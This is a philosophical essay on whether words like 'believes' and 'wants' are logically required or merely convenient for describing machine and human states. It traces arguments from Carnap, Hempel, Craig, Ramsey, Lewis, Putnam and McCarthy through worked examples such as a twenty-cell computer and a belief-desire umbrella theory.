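# Whether mental vocabulary is required to describe machine states, or only convenient

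## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People use words such as "believes", "knows", "wants" and "intends" to explain and predict one another's behavior, and they apply the same words to machines. A driver might say that the navigation system thinks the car is on the parallel road, and a technician might say that a thermostat believes the room is cold. These words are mental vocabulary, and an ascription is a statement that a system has a particular mental quality. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether describing a machine requires ascriptions or whether they are a convenience that anyone with enough time and data could do without. The same question arises for people, since a brain is also a physical system.

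In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that ascribing beliefs or wants is "perhaps never logically required even for humans". But he added that stating fairly briefly what is known about a machine's condition "may require ascribing mental qualities or qualities isomorphic to them", that is, qualities with the same structure under other names. He uses "require" in two senses, logically necessary and necessary for a brief description, so a reader can accept one claim and reject the other.

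The dispute is about what we would lose if we described machines without mental words, and whether other words could make up for the loss. Nearly everyone involved accepts that a computer is a physical thing whose program and inputs determine what it does next. McCarthy had thermostats and operating systems in mind, but the question now comes up most often about language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that its developers train to predict text and usually train further to act as an assistant. It answers in fluent prose, and its users readily say what it believes or wants.

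### Four senses of "required"

A vocabulary can be required in at least four ways:

- by definition, if no sentence without its words is equivalent to the sentence that has them;
- for deduction, if without its words some consequences about observable behaviour can no longer be derived;
- for brevity, if without its words people can state what they know only at impractical length;
- for explanation, if without its words a real regularity goes unstated, even when someone can predict every single event.

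Temperature, which is not a mental term, shows that a word can be dispensable in some of these senses and useful in others. In a dilute gas, a given temperature is a given average energy of motion of the molecules. A physicist can therefore define the word in terms of molecules, so for gases at least it is not required by definition. It is not required for deduction either, because someone with enough patience could start from the position and momentum of every molecule and calculate how high the mercury will stand in a thermometer. But the molecular description is far longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes each molecule with six numbers, three for position and three for momentum, and a litre of air holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The calculation would also predict each case separately, leaving unstated the general fact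 that two bodies left in contact come to the same temperature whatever their material.

The molecular definition of temperature applies only to some kinds of system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that a plasma has a temperature although its molecules have broken apart, and that a vacuum can have one although it contains no molecules. Many philosophers still treat temperature as a textbook case of successful reduction, with a separate physical account for each kind of system. Similarly, "believes" could have one physical definition for this thermostat and another for that operating system, with no single physical definition that covers both.

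Mental vocabulary may be easy to do without in the deductive sense, as a theorem by the logician William Craig shows. Suppose a psychological theory contains words for mental states and words for observable behaviour, and a computer could list its theorems one after another. Craig found a way to turn the theorems that mention only behaviour into a proper set of axioms, which Ketland explains in *Craig's Theorem*. His method writes the first of these theorems once, joins the second to itself so that it appears twice, writes the third three times, and so on. Anyone can then test whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions, running the list to that place and comparing. The new theory has every behavioural consequence of the old one and no mental words, and the method works even if nobody can define those words in terms of behaviour. However, the new theory has infinitely many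 axioms, which nobody could have written down without the original theory. The philosopher Hartry Field, whom Ketland quotes, called the method "bizarre trickery" because it does nothing to explain the phenomena from a few principles. Other critics deny that anyone can separate observational words from theoretical ones cleanly enough to apply the method.

A language that only makes proofs shorter can still be necessary in practice. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) works through an example by the logician George Boolos. The premises are that the number one has a certain property, that whenever a number has it the next number has it too, and that three equations define a very fast-growing function f. The conclusion is that the number f(5,5) has the property. This follows because one can go from each number to the next until reaching f(5,5). But f(5,5) is larger than the number of atoms in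 the universe, and in first-order logic, where one can generalise about objects but not about their properties, a proof without lemmas needs a comparable number of steps. Boolos gave a short proof in second-order logic, which allows general statements about properties. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), lemmas would not make the first-order proof feasible, because the lemma one needs is itself a statement about properties. So the conclusion can be deduced without the richer language, but the proof would be too long for anyone to write down.

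The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a square peg to illustrate the difference between deduction and explanation. The peg is slightly less than an inch across, and it passes through a one-inch square hole but not through a one-inch round one, because it is rigid and its diagonal is about 1.4 inches. Putnam held that even if someone could deduce the same outcome from a description of the peg and the board as clouds of elementary particles, the deduction would explain nothing, because it would bury the relevant features under irrelevant ones. Lugg replied in *Putnam on reductionism* that one can insist that any deduction from the laws explains, and that Putnam has shown only that some explanations are more revealing than others. Lugg added that reducing one science to another requires derivability, which Putnam's example does not challenge. Anyone who claims that explanation requires mental words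 therefore needs to say what counts as an explanation, and people with different accounts will classify the same case differently.

A short definition does not make a term worth having. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) compared an object's centre of gravity with his own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. Both are mathematical points with exact definitions, and both phrases abbreviate a long calculation. Engineers can use the centre of gravity to predict in general when a loaded lorry will tip over, by checking whether it still lies above the wheelbase, but no one has found anything to say about the lost sock centre.

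### Knowing part of a state

The state of a system is its complete internal condition at one moment. For a gas, it is the position and momentum of every molecule; for a digital computer, it is the contents of every memory cell and register. Observers almost never know all of it. Someone who sees steam over a cup of coffee knows that the coffee is hot, which is information about its state even though it doesn't give the position of any molecule.

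One can make an observer's partial knowledge precise by treating it as a set of states. McCarthy remarks that information requires a space of possibilities. A piece of information divides that space into the states it allows and the states it excludes. "The coffee is at 80 degrees" allows an enormous set of molecular arrangements. Learning more shrinks the set, and complete knowledge of the state would leave only one member. The question about brevity is then how long the shortest description of the observer's set is in a given vocabulary.

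### Fixed by the state, definable in physical words

The claim that the physical facts determine the mental facts is easy to confuse with the claim that mental words can be defined in physical words.

Philosophers call the first relation supervenience. One sort of property supervenes on another when there cannot be a difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must share the original's colours and shapes, because the arrangement of molecules fixes those. But it is not by El Greco, because that depends on the painting's history. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, makes the same point with a dollar bill. The ink on the paper fixes the shapes, but whether the paper is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where.

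To describe a machine in mental terms, one has to ask which facts determine what it knows or believes. Two computers can be in exactly the same internal state, each with a record that a certain account is empty, though only one record is correct. If knowledge requires truth, at most one of the computers knows that the account is empty. A machine's internal state alone therefore does not determine what it knows, and on some philosophical views it does not determine what the machine believes either.

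One set of properties can supervene on another without being definable in terms of it. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events*, gives the example of truth in a formal language. Two sentences with the same symbols in the same order cannot differ in truth, yet Alfred Tarski proved that, in a consistent language with enough arithmetic, no description in terms of the language's syntax picks out all and only the true sentences. Davidson warned against pressing the comparison, since he had no such proof for mental words. He also allowed that if a mental term has finitely many cases, a physical equivalent may well exist, though it might be a "lengthy and uninstructive alternation", meaning a list of physical arrangements joined by "or".

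A digital computer with a fixed memory has finitely many states, so any property that depends only on its state has a definition of this kind, namely a list of the states that have the property. Whether the list is equivalent to the mental sentence depends on the standard of equivalence. The two are true in the same cases, but a person can understand the sentence without being able to give any entry in the list.

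### A machine with twenty cells

Imagine a shared computer with only 20 memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. It has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible states. It refuses to run a user's program, and an operator learns only that the machine believes the user's quota is used up. McCarthy lists this belief among several that might explain such a refusal. How long a description does the operator need to pass on what they learned without the word "believes"?

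Suppose first that the belief is just the state of one cell, cell 7, which holds 1 when the program has recorded that the quota is gone. The other 19 cells can hold anything, so 524,288 states are compatible with what the operator knows. Listing them all at 20 digits a state takes 10,485,760 digits, or about 3,500 pages at 3,000 digits a page. A shorter method is to put all possible states in a standard order and mark each with a 1 if it is compatible and a 0 if it is not. That takes 1,048,576 digits, or about 350 pages. Most sets of states have no description much shorter than this, because there are far more sets than short descriptions. Giving every set its own name does not help. Dennett makes this point about pictures made of 900 black or white dots, where a system with a name for every possible picture needs names as long as the pictures.

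But unlike most sets, this one can be described completely in four words, "Cell 7 holds 1", with no psychological terms. The 3,500 pages are needed only to list the states one by one, and a low-level vocabulary can express more than lists.

Now suppose the operator does not know which cell matters. There are 20 possible designs, each with 524,288 compatible states, and the operator no longer knows enough to say "cell 7 holds 1". The operator can still say "the machine believes the quota is used up" or, in terms any programmer would recognise, "the quota flag is set". A flag is a cell that a program reserves for the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the operator can refer to the quota flag without knowing where it is. This phrase is as short as the mental one and leaves the same room for error, because a program can set a flag by mistake.

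A defender of mental vocabulary can change the machine again, this time removing the quota flag. Ten cells now store the user's consumption as a number from 0 to 1,023, and ten more store the limit in the same way. The program compares the two numbers whenever someone submits a job. Consumption has reached the limit in 524,800 of the states, and a logical formula that compares the numbers cell by cell can pick out those states with 38 mentions of cells. "The quota flag is set" is false of this machine, while "it believes the quota is used up" arguably applies to both designs. The engineer can reply with a broader phrase, such as "the quota check comes out positive", and the defender can look for a third design that the new phrase doesn't describe.

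One could also argue that the two sentences never had the same content. An operator who hears "it believes the quota is used up" and guesses what the machine is for may expect it to refuse further jobs and to change its response once someone raises the limit. An engineer would get those expectations from a description of the program. It is debatable whether the mental sentence itself carries the extra information or listeners supply it out of habit from dealing with people.

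### Two rivals, and two ways of being convenient

There are two alternatives to mental vocabulary. One is low-level physical description, in terms of cells, voltages or molecules. The other is high-level vocabulary that isn't mental, such as flags, checks, queues, control loops, and whatever else engineers and scientists may devise. An argument against one alternative may not rule out the other. If a cell-by-cell description would be too long to use, people need some higher-level vocabulary, but it takes a further argument to show that they need "believes" and "wants". McCarthy's phrase about qualities "isomorphic" to mental ones allows for the second alternative, at least where its terms share the structure of the mental ones. In those cases, though, the engineer may have only renamed the mental vocabulary rather than replaced it.

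Someone who calls mental words "only convenient" might mean that they are convenient because they are brief, as "temperature" is, in which case people could go on using them indefinitely. Or they might mean that the words are convenient only until something better replaces them. In the early nineteenth century, engineers reasoned well about steam engines in terms of caloric, a supposed fluid of heat that physicists later abandoned. Eliminativism, the view that mental vocabulary belongs to a false theory which a better one will replace, predicts that the concept of belief will be abandoned too. We can't tell which case a word belongs to just because it is short and useful today, since "caloric" was also short and useful.

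## Whether mental words could be translated or dropped, 1932 to 1964

Long before there were programs to describe, philosophers argued about whether psychology needs mental words to describe people. Around 1930, the logical positivists in Vienna, who wanted to rid science of untestable claims, proposed that all the sciences should share the language of physics, because any observer can check a statement in it. Psychology was a difficult case because a statement like "Mr. A is excited" seems to report something that only Mr. A can observe.

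### Translating psychology into physics

Rudolf Carnap (1932), in *Psychology in Physical Language*, claimed that every sentence of psychology translates into a sentence about the physical state of somebody's body. He compared "Mr. A is now excited" with the statement that a wooden support is very firm. People judge a support's firmness from its shape and colour and are sometimes wrong, so the statement must mean more than that the wood looks a certain way. Carnap took it to mean that the wood has an inner structure that lets it carry a light load without noticeably bending. Physicists do not suppose that firmness is a hidden force in addition to this structure. Carnap treated excitement the same way, taking the sentence about Mr. A to mean that his body, especially his nervous system, is in a state marked by rapid pulse and breathing, and that certain stimuli would make him move about in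 agitation or answer questions vehemently or unsatisfactorily.

Most psychologists of the time would have replied that the excitement is a conscious state that accompanies the bodily one. Carnap answered that a sentence means no more than what someone can test about it, and that no observation of Mr. A could reveal the extra state. Mr. A's own report does not help, he thought, because a listener has to understand it before deciding whether to accept it, and understanding it means knowing how to test it. A sentence that had no meaning before would not gain one by appearing in the sky. This part of the argument depends on the principle that untestable sentences are meaningless, and someone who rejects it can go on believing in the extra state.

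Carnap held that psychologists could keep their vocabulary for their own purposes, provided that definitions linked it to physical terms. Given such definitions, mental words would not be required. He left open whether the laws of psychology follow from those of physics. He also admitted that nobody knew enough physiology to say which processes in the nervous system make up excitement. Until somebody did, the translation had to identify the bodily state by its effects. At least one effect on his list, unsatisfactory answers to questions, is not obviously physical, because whether an answer is unsatisfactory depends on what the question meant.

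Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science close to the group, offered a similar translation of "Paul has a toothache" in 1935. Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, quotes some of Hempel's conditions, which include Paul's words and gestures but also his blood pressure, his digestion and processes in his central nervous system. Thinking about what "toothache" means can't show anyone how toothache affects blood pressure. Crawford therefore rejects the textbook account of Carnap and Hempel as "logical behaviourists", which claims they held that a mental sentence means the same as a sentence about behaviour, just as "triangle" means a three-sided figure. His best evidence is a 1933 letter from Carnap to the philosopher Herbert Feigl about a person who has a visual image of a house. Carnap wrote that a sentence about the electrochemical condition of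 the person's body would be equivalent to the mental sentence given the laws of nature, and not by logic alone.

If Crawford is right, Carnap promised that scientists would find, for each mental term, a physical condition present in exactly the same cases, which is more modest than promising a synonym. Whether such a discovery would make mental words dispensable by definition depends on how strictly one reads "equivalent". The discovery would also have to wait for physiology, whereas philosophers could try translating mental terms into descriptions of behaviour at once.

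### Beliefs and wants in a circle

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained what mental words ordinarily mean. He argued that to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak in certain ways, with no need for a hidden event behind the behaviour. For example, someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin tends to say so, object when others deny it, skate warily, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. But "warily", "imagine" and "warn" are mental words too. As Crawford points out, Ryle made no attempt to remove such words from his analyses, and he agreed that physics, chemistry and physiology alone cannot describe a person's thinking.

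Someone trying to define belief by behavior might start by saying that a skater believes the ice is thin if she keeps off it. This fails for a skater who has bet her friends that she will fall in, and who walks onto the ice because she believes it is thin. The definition therefore needs to add that she wants to stay dry, but "wants" is another mental word. One could define wanting to stay dry as keeping off ice that one believes to be thin, but that definition contains "believes". One could instead require that she say "I want to stay dry", but she might be joking, so she also has to mean it. Each repair deals with one kind of counterexample but brings in another mental word.

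A skater's behaviour also does not determine which combination of belief and want she has. If she keeps off the ice, she may believe it is thin and want to stay dry, but she would also keep off it if she believed it was thick and wanted to get wet.

In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm argued that anyone who tries to define belief in terms of behaviour will end up using another term of the same family, such as "wants", "expects" or "means". His test for such terms, adapted from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, was whether a sentence using one could be true even if the thing it mentions didn't exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there was none, but he couldn't sit in a tub that didn't exist. Chisholm held that we need sentences like the one about the honest man to describe people's beliefs, but not to describe merely physical things.

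Behavioural definitions look most promising in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls what the subject wants. In 1946 the psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues defined what it is for a rat to expect food at a certain place, a definition Hempel (1958) quotes in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*. Experimenters deprive the rat of food, train it on a path, then block that path and put the rat back on it. The rat expects food at the place if it then runs down another path that points there. The definition replaces "wants food" with "deprived of food", and experimenters can measure deprivation in hours. But the substitute is imperfect even in a laboratory, because a deprived rat can be too frightened to eat.

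Definitions of this form also have a logical fault, which Carnap had pointed out. In standard logic, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so a rat that has never been near the maze would count as expecting food there. Carnap proposed defining the term only for rats under test. If a rat meets the test conditions, then it expects food at the place if and only if it runs down that path. This leaves the term undefined for all other rats, so the definition cannot replace the word "expects" in sentences about them.

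Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, illustrated the circle with knowing and wanting, each of which is described in terms of the other. Someone who knows the answer to a question tends to give it if she wants to, and someone who wants to answer correctly tends to do so if she knows the answer. Putnam thought Ryle's comparison of minds to universities failed because we can say which arrangements of buildings, administrators, professors and students make up a university, but we can characterise mental states only by their relations to one another and to behaviour.

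Later philosophers accepted the circle and built it into their definitions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version. A desire for something is a tendency to do whatever would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A belief is a tendency to do whatever would satisfy one's desires if that belief, and one's other beliefs, were true. These definitions connect the two words, but as they stand they cannot eliminate both. The circle is therefore a strong argument against defining beliefs one by one in terms of visible behaviour. It does not count against a definition in terms of brain states, if physiologists could find one, and it leaves open whether all the mental words could be defined at once.

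### Quine's double standard

In section 45 of *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine agreed with Chisholm that mental terms can be explained only by using other mental terms. Unlike Chisholm, he concluded that these terms have no proper basis and that a science of them would be empty. Brentano had concluded that they are indispensable and deserve a science of their own.

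Quine's reason came from his work on translation. He held that two manuals for translating the same foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still translate some sentences differently. There would then be no fact about which manual was right. Someone who reports what another person believes has to find a sentence of their own that fits the other person's state of mind, which Quine compared to acting a part. He therefore thought reports of belief are as indeterminate as translations.

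In "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality", Quine allowed only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms, but he went on using mental words in daily life and said that they are not dispensable in practice. Quine and Brentano could agree that translation fails and still disagree about whether there are beliefs, so the failure of translation cannot settle that question by itself. Quine's view needs the further claim about translation manuals, and anyone who thinks there is usually a fact about what a speaker means has little reason to follow him in leaving beliefs out of the ultimate description of reality.

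### Deriving behaviour without mental words

William Craig's theorem of 1953 shows that a word nobody can define may still be unnecessary for deriving predictions. Ketland's statement of the theorem assumes that a computer can check whether a sentence contains only observational words. Craig's axioms repeat the nth observational theorem n times, so that a computer can count the repetitions to determine how far down the endless list of theorems to look. Without that limit, its search for a missing sentence would never end.

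Here is a belief-desire theory small enough to work through:

- Anyone who hears a forecast of rain believes that it will rain.
- Anyone wearing a new suit wants to stay dry.
- Anyone who believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella.

We can treat hearing a forecast, wearing a new suit and taking an umbrella as observable. The theory implies that anyone who hears the forecast and wears a new suit takes an umbrella, a sentence that doesn't mention beliefs or wants. If this sentence is true of a group of people, we can make all three postulates true of them by counting those who heard the forecast as believing that it will rain, and those in new suits as wanting to stay dry. Everything the postulates imply about observable behaviour must then be true of that group too, so every other observational theorem follows from this one sentence.

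Yet "believes" cannot be defined in observational words in this theory. Two people who heard no forecast, wear old clothes and carry no umbrella may differ in whether they believe that it will rain, and both cases are consistent with the postulates. Behaviour can still be deduced without the word.

Craig's method would produce an axiom for every observational theorem instead of the single sentence. The axioms would include trivial ones such as "anyone who takes an umbrella takes an umbrella", each repeated a number of times that depends on its place in the list. A person can shorten the list by hand here because the theory is tiny. Hempel reports two further results of Craig's that rule this out as a general policy. Some theories have observational consequences that no finite set of observational axioms covers, and no general procedure can identify these theories.

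### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel used the theorem to sharpen an argument that some psychologists already made against inner states. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had reasoned that if an observable cause leads by law to an inner state, which leads by law to a piece of behaviour, then psychologists may as well study how the behaviour depends on the cause and ignore the inner state. Hempel turned this into a dilemma for all theoretical terms, meaning terms for things that nobody observes directly. According to the dilemma, such terms are unnecessary if they fail to connect observations with one another, and also if they succeed, because a law that connects the observations directly can then replace them.

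Craig's theorem looks like a proof of the first half. Hempel answered that scientists want more from a theory than deductions from some observations to others. They want it to be economical, but Craig's method produces infinitely many axioms, which would be unmanageable in practice. They also want it to suggest new hypotheses, which a list of repeated sentences is unlikely to do. His most interesting objection was that replacing the theory in this way can eliminate inductive predictions, which the evidence supports but does not guarantee.

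In Hempel's simplified theory of white phosphorus, the substance has five observable marks. It smells of garlic, it dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and it burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, which means that it bursts into flame when the air around it is warmer than that. But the theory gives no set of observations that would guarantee that a lump is white phosphorus. The theory would hold even if no white phosphorus existed, so its only observational consequences are truths of logic, and Craig's axioms for it are empty. A chemist who found all five marks in one lump would still infer that it was white phosphorus and predict that it would catch fire on a hot day.

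Ascribing a belief often lets people predict one observable act from others. Suppose a theory says only that people who believe a storm is coming bring in the washing, shut the windows, put the car away and cancel the picnic. Each act can have another cause, so the theory implies nothing about which observable acts go together. A neighbour who sees the first three will still infer the belief and expect the picnic to be cancelled.

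One can resist Hempel's conclusion. The chemist's inference seems to need an assumption that is not in the theory, that things with all five marks are usually white phosphorus. Once the chemist adds it, it follows that things with all five marks usually catch fire above 30°C. The chemist could keep that statement after dropping the word "phosphorus", because it is about observable things. Hempel could reply that the chemist may never have seen such a lump burn, and has reason to expect it only because the five marks together indicate a single substance. But then the chemist needs the word to see why the evidence supports the prediction, which is closer to needing it for explanation than for deduction.

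Hempel also separated the question of whether scientists can do without a term from the question of whether it refers to anything. He held that to say a learning theory's drives and habit strengths exist is to say that the theory is true. If the theory were true, its terms would refer to something real even if they were all defined in observational words and served only as shorthand. So showing that people could drop the word "belief" does not show that there are no beliefs.

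### Keeping the structure without the names

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had already found a shorter way to remove theoretical words. One joins all the postulates into a single sentence, replaces each theoretical word with a variable, and says that there are properties that make the result true. For the umbrella theory, the Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties, X and Y, such that anyone who hears a forecast of rain has X, anyone in a new suit has Y, and anyone who has both takes an umbrella. In symbols, with H for hearing the forecast, S for wearing a new suit and U for taking an umbrella, it is

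∃X ∃Y ∀p [(Hp → Xp) ∧ (Sp → Yp) ∧ ((Xp ∧ Yp) → Up)].

A Ramsey sentence has the same observational consequences as the original theory, and it is finite if the theory is. But Hempel thought that it avoids only the names of unobservable things, because it still implies that there are properties arranged as the theory describes. The Ramsey sentence of a psychological theory therefore drops the word "belief" but still implies that something plays the role the theory gives to beliefs.

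This is also inconvenient in practice. To add that Anna believes it will rain, someone has to put "and Anna has X" inside the same long sentence, because X stands for nothing in particular outside it. If Ben believes it too, that has to go inside as well. With the word "believes", people can make each report separately.

Carnap came to think of psychological terms as theoretical. In remarks he added in 1957, he allowed that everyday words such as "excited" might stand for dispositions to behave. For scientific psychology, he now preferred to introduce terms through the postulates of a theory, with rules connecting them to observation.

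David Lewis turned Ramsey's method into a way of defining mental words in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He proposed collecting the platitudes everyone knows about how perceptions, mental states and actions cause one another, and replacing all the mental words with variables at once. Pain is then whatever state occupies pain's place in the one set of states that fits the platitudes, or comes near enough. Lewis compared this to a detective who tells how X, Y and Z committed a murder without yet knowing who they are. The story defines the three roles together, and later evidence shows who filled them. Likewise, if physiologists find that a certain brain state occupies pain's place, it follows that pain is that brain state.

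Lewis defined the mental words together, so none of his definitions has to use a mental word, and he avoids the circularity that defeated the behaviourists. His method does need a richer theory than the one about umbrellas. That Ramsey sentence is true if X is hearing the forecast and Y is wearing a new suit, as long as everyone who does both takes an umbrella, so it conveys almost nothing about minds. Lewis's platitudes are about causes and are very numerous, so far fewer sets of states fit them. He also held that if two sets fitted equally well, the mental words would name nothing.

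If the method works, mental words are not required by definition. But the equivalent of "Anna believes it will rain" would contain the whole of common-sense psychology, so people would still need mental words for brevity. The equivalent would also have the same structure as the mental description, which is close to what McCarthy later meant by qualities "isomorphic" to mental ones.

### Putnam's robots

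Putnam had already objected to treating everyday mental words as terms of a theory. He argued that if "angry" were such a term, "I am angry" would be a hypothesis. A person could sensibly say "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure", and research might one day show that pain does not exist. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend was willing to accept this, but Putnam was not. He held that people also use mental words to report their own states directly, and that this use is part of what the words mean. His objection is stronger for pain than for belief, since people sometimes find out from their own behaviour that they never really believed something.

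Putnam's main device was a thought experiment about robots, although his stated concern was "how we should speak about humans". He first used it in a 1960 paper, which he summarised in 1964. He imagined a community of robots that speak English and know no more about their insides than an ancient Greek knew about the nervous system. In the simplest version, a robot says that something looks red whenever a certain switch, flip-flop 72, is on. The robots discover this connection after centuries of research. Some robot philosophers conclude that seeming to see red just is having flip-flop 72 on. Others object, with some justification, that the two phrases differ in meaning, because a robot can say that something looks red without any evidence or any knowledge of flip-flops, but needs a theory and some observations before it can say that flip-flop 72 is on.

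The robots' designers would know exactly what the robots contained, yet the mental and physical phrases would still not be synonyms. So the difference in meaning between "it looks red to me" and a sentence about neurons is no evidence that people contain anything besides neurons. Putnam argued that the puzzle must arise for any system that uses language, builds theories, has sense organs, and must do research to learn how it is made. He also noted that robots built from different parts could share one psychology, in which case no single physical phrase could translate a mental phrase for all of them.

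The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that a person says something looks red because she knows that she is having the sensation, whereas a switch, flip-flop 72, merely causes the robot to speak. Putnam agreed that a switch wired straight to the voice was too simple a model, but argued that a robot could have further internal states, related to one another and to its behaviour as knowing and wishing are in people. One of these states would play the part in the robot's behaviour that knowing plays in ours. Putnam put "knows" in quotation marks when describing such a robot because he had not yet considered whether it was conscious.

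To consider whether a robot could be conscious, Putnam imagined Oscar, a robot that obeys the same psychological laws as human beings. He found that the usual arguments against Oscar's being conscious fail. One is that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a record plays back music. Putnam answered that a robot that grew up among people and learned from them could invent a joke its programmer had never thought of. Paul Ziff had argued that a thing made of mechanisms is not alive and so cannot be conscious. Putnam replied that the same design in soft, protoplasm-like material might count as alive, and that it would be strange if so much depended on the material. He thought the arguments in Oscar's favour were no better. For example, even if human sensations are brain processes, that does not show that a robot without a brain has sensations.

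Putnam concluded that the question of whether robots like Oscar are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat such robots as fellow members of their linguistic community, and until they do, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to include the robots, because he thought discriminating by the hardness of someone's parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote" and doubted some of the assumptions about people behind Putnam's supposition that a robot could share their psychology.

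Even if Putnam was right that whether a robot is conscious depends on a decision to admit it to the community, whether it has knowledge and beliefs may not depend on that decision. By his own account, a robot could have a state that plays the role of knowing, and an engineer who learned that it was in that state could predict some of what it would say and do, whether or not anyone had admitted it.

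## McCarthy's case that brief reports of a machine's state need mental terms, 1976 to 1983

Putnam imagined robots in order to think about people, but John McCarthy was trying to build programs that reason, and he wanted to know what people need to be able to say about such machines when they use, repair or design them. He asked how to ascribe mental qualities to physical systems, which is the converse of the question philosophers had mostly asked, how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones. For example, he asked when it would be right to say that a travel-booking machine knows a customer wants a reservation to Boston, and that it can provide one but won't.

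### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy proposed two tests for ascribing mental qualities to a machine. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat passes the first test but barely passes the second. McCarthy called it legitimate partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy, but he agreed that nobody needs to do so to study a thermostat. He thought ascription was most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, and most useful for those whose structure we hardly know.

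The test of legitimacy is hard to apply. If Anna believes that a room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a jumper, shut the window or complain. A thermostat with the same belief will only turn on the heat, so the two ascriptions seem to express different amounts of information. McCarthy responded by ascribing mental qualities one at a time. He refused in advance to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X", because the machines of the time had "rather varied little minds" and a machine can have beliefs without, for example, having beliefs about beliefs. On this approach, Anna and the thermostat are alike only in that each has registered that the room is cold and will act on it, given its goals. Anyone who thinks that this falls short of belief will reject the thermostat example from the start.

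### From a practical theory to a brief report

McCarthy rewrote his central claim between 1976 and 1979. In April 1976, he conceded that mental qualities are perhaps never logically required, but wrote that "a practical theory of the behavior of machines or humans" may require them or qualities isomorphic to them. He kept this wording in a December 1976 draft, whose abstract described ascribing such qualities as "correct and useful if done conservatively". By 1979 he had dropped the reference to a practical theory and held instead that mental qualities may be required to express reasonably briefly what someone actually knows about a machine's state in a particular situation. He also replaced "useful" in the abstract with "sometimes necessary".

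McCarthy later claimed a stronger kind of need for mental terms than he had in 1976, but for the narrower task of reporting a machine's state. A theory of behaviour has to make predictions, so the 1976 claim would be false if someone produced a practical theory that did without beliefs. A report about a state need not predict anything, so an operator who says the system believes a user's quota is exhausted can be right, and brief, even if nobody has a theory of how such systems behave. The later claim is also easier to check, since we can compare the lengths of two reports, whereas people will disagree about which theories are practical.

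The new wording depends on a distinction McCarthy and Patrick Hayes drew in 1969. A representation is metaphysically adequate if it can express the complete facts, whether or not anyone can learn them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that the positions and velocities of all the particles in the universe gave such a representation. A representation is epistemologically adequate if it can express the information someone actually has.

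McCarthy illustrated this with a program that looks at a cup of hot coffee through a television camera. A language for the positions of molecules is useless to the program because it has no such information. He added that the quantities of fluid dynamics, such as density and pressure at each point, would be useless too. These quantities are high-level compared with molecules, so even a high-level vocabulary can fail to express what an observer knows if it doesn't fit what that observer can find out.

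In a note to the 1979 text, McCarthy summarised the whole paper as an argument that epistemologically adequate representations of facts about machines need mental concepts, especially for future intelligent machines. The note omits the word "may" and the clause about isomorphic qualities, so its claim is stronger than that of the sentence it explains.

McCarthy seems to argue that partial knowledge of a machine's state often takes too long to express in terms of cells and voltages, but can be expressed in a sentence about what the machine believes. The argument doesn't settle whether some other vocabulary would work as well, as "the quota flag is set" sometimes did for the machine with twenty cells.

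### Six reasons, even with the full listing

McCarthy applied his argument to an unfavourable case, a program whose complete listing we have. We can find out what the program will do by simulating it together with its environment, without any concept of belief. Deduction therefore doesn't require mental terms here, and McCarthy didn't say it did. He gave six other reasons for using them.

First, a program's listing determines what it would do from each state, but its current state is usually hidden, and what we can discover about that state may be easiest to express in terms of beliefs and goals. Second, simulation may be far too slow. McCarthy supposed that it might be slower than the program by a factor of a billion, so that one second of the program's activity would take about 32 years to reproduce. We may also lack usable information about the environment, and yet be able to work out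 without a computer what a program with certain beliefs will do.

Third, ascribing beliefs to a machine may let us derive general statements about its behavior that no finite number of simulations could establish. For example, a system that believes a user's quota is exhausted will refuse that user's jobs whatever they contain, and there are infinitely many possible jobs to simulate. However, a programmer could also prove this from the program listing by noting that the quota check comes before any step that depends on the job's contents. This reason therefore counts against relying on simulation, but not against other high-level descriptions.

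The next reason is that a structure of beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than a program listing, and is likely to be close to what the designer had in mind. Another is that a repairer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then examine only enough detail to see how the machine represents that belief and what caused it. The last reason, which McCarthy had not yet included in April 1976, is that the best way to express the difference between two programs may be as a difference in beliefs. Two route planners with the same code might send drivers different ways because one believes that a bridge is closed.

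McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological, because they concern limits on what people can learn, predict and generalise about. He suggested that such limits may be the general reason for ascribing higher levels of organisation to anything. But most of the higher levels in a computer are not mental. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up a processor that executes instructions, and programming languages let people ignore those instructions. A programmer can also ignore the gates, because the values of the program's variables determine what happens next.

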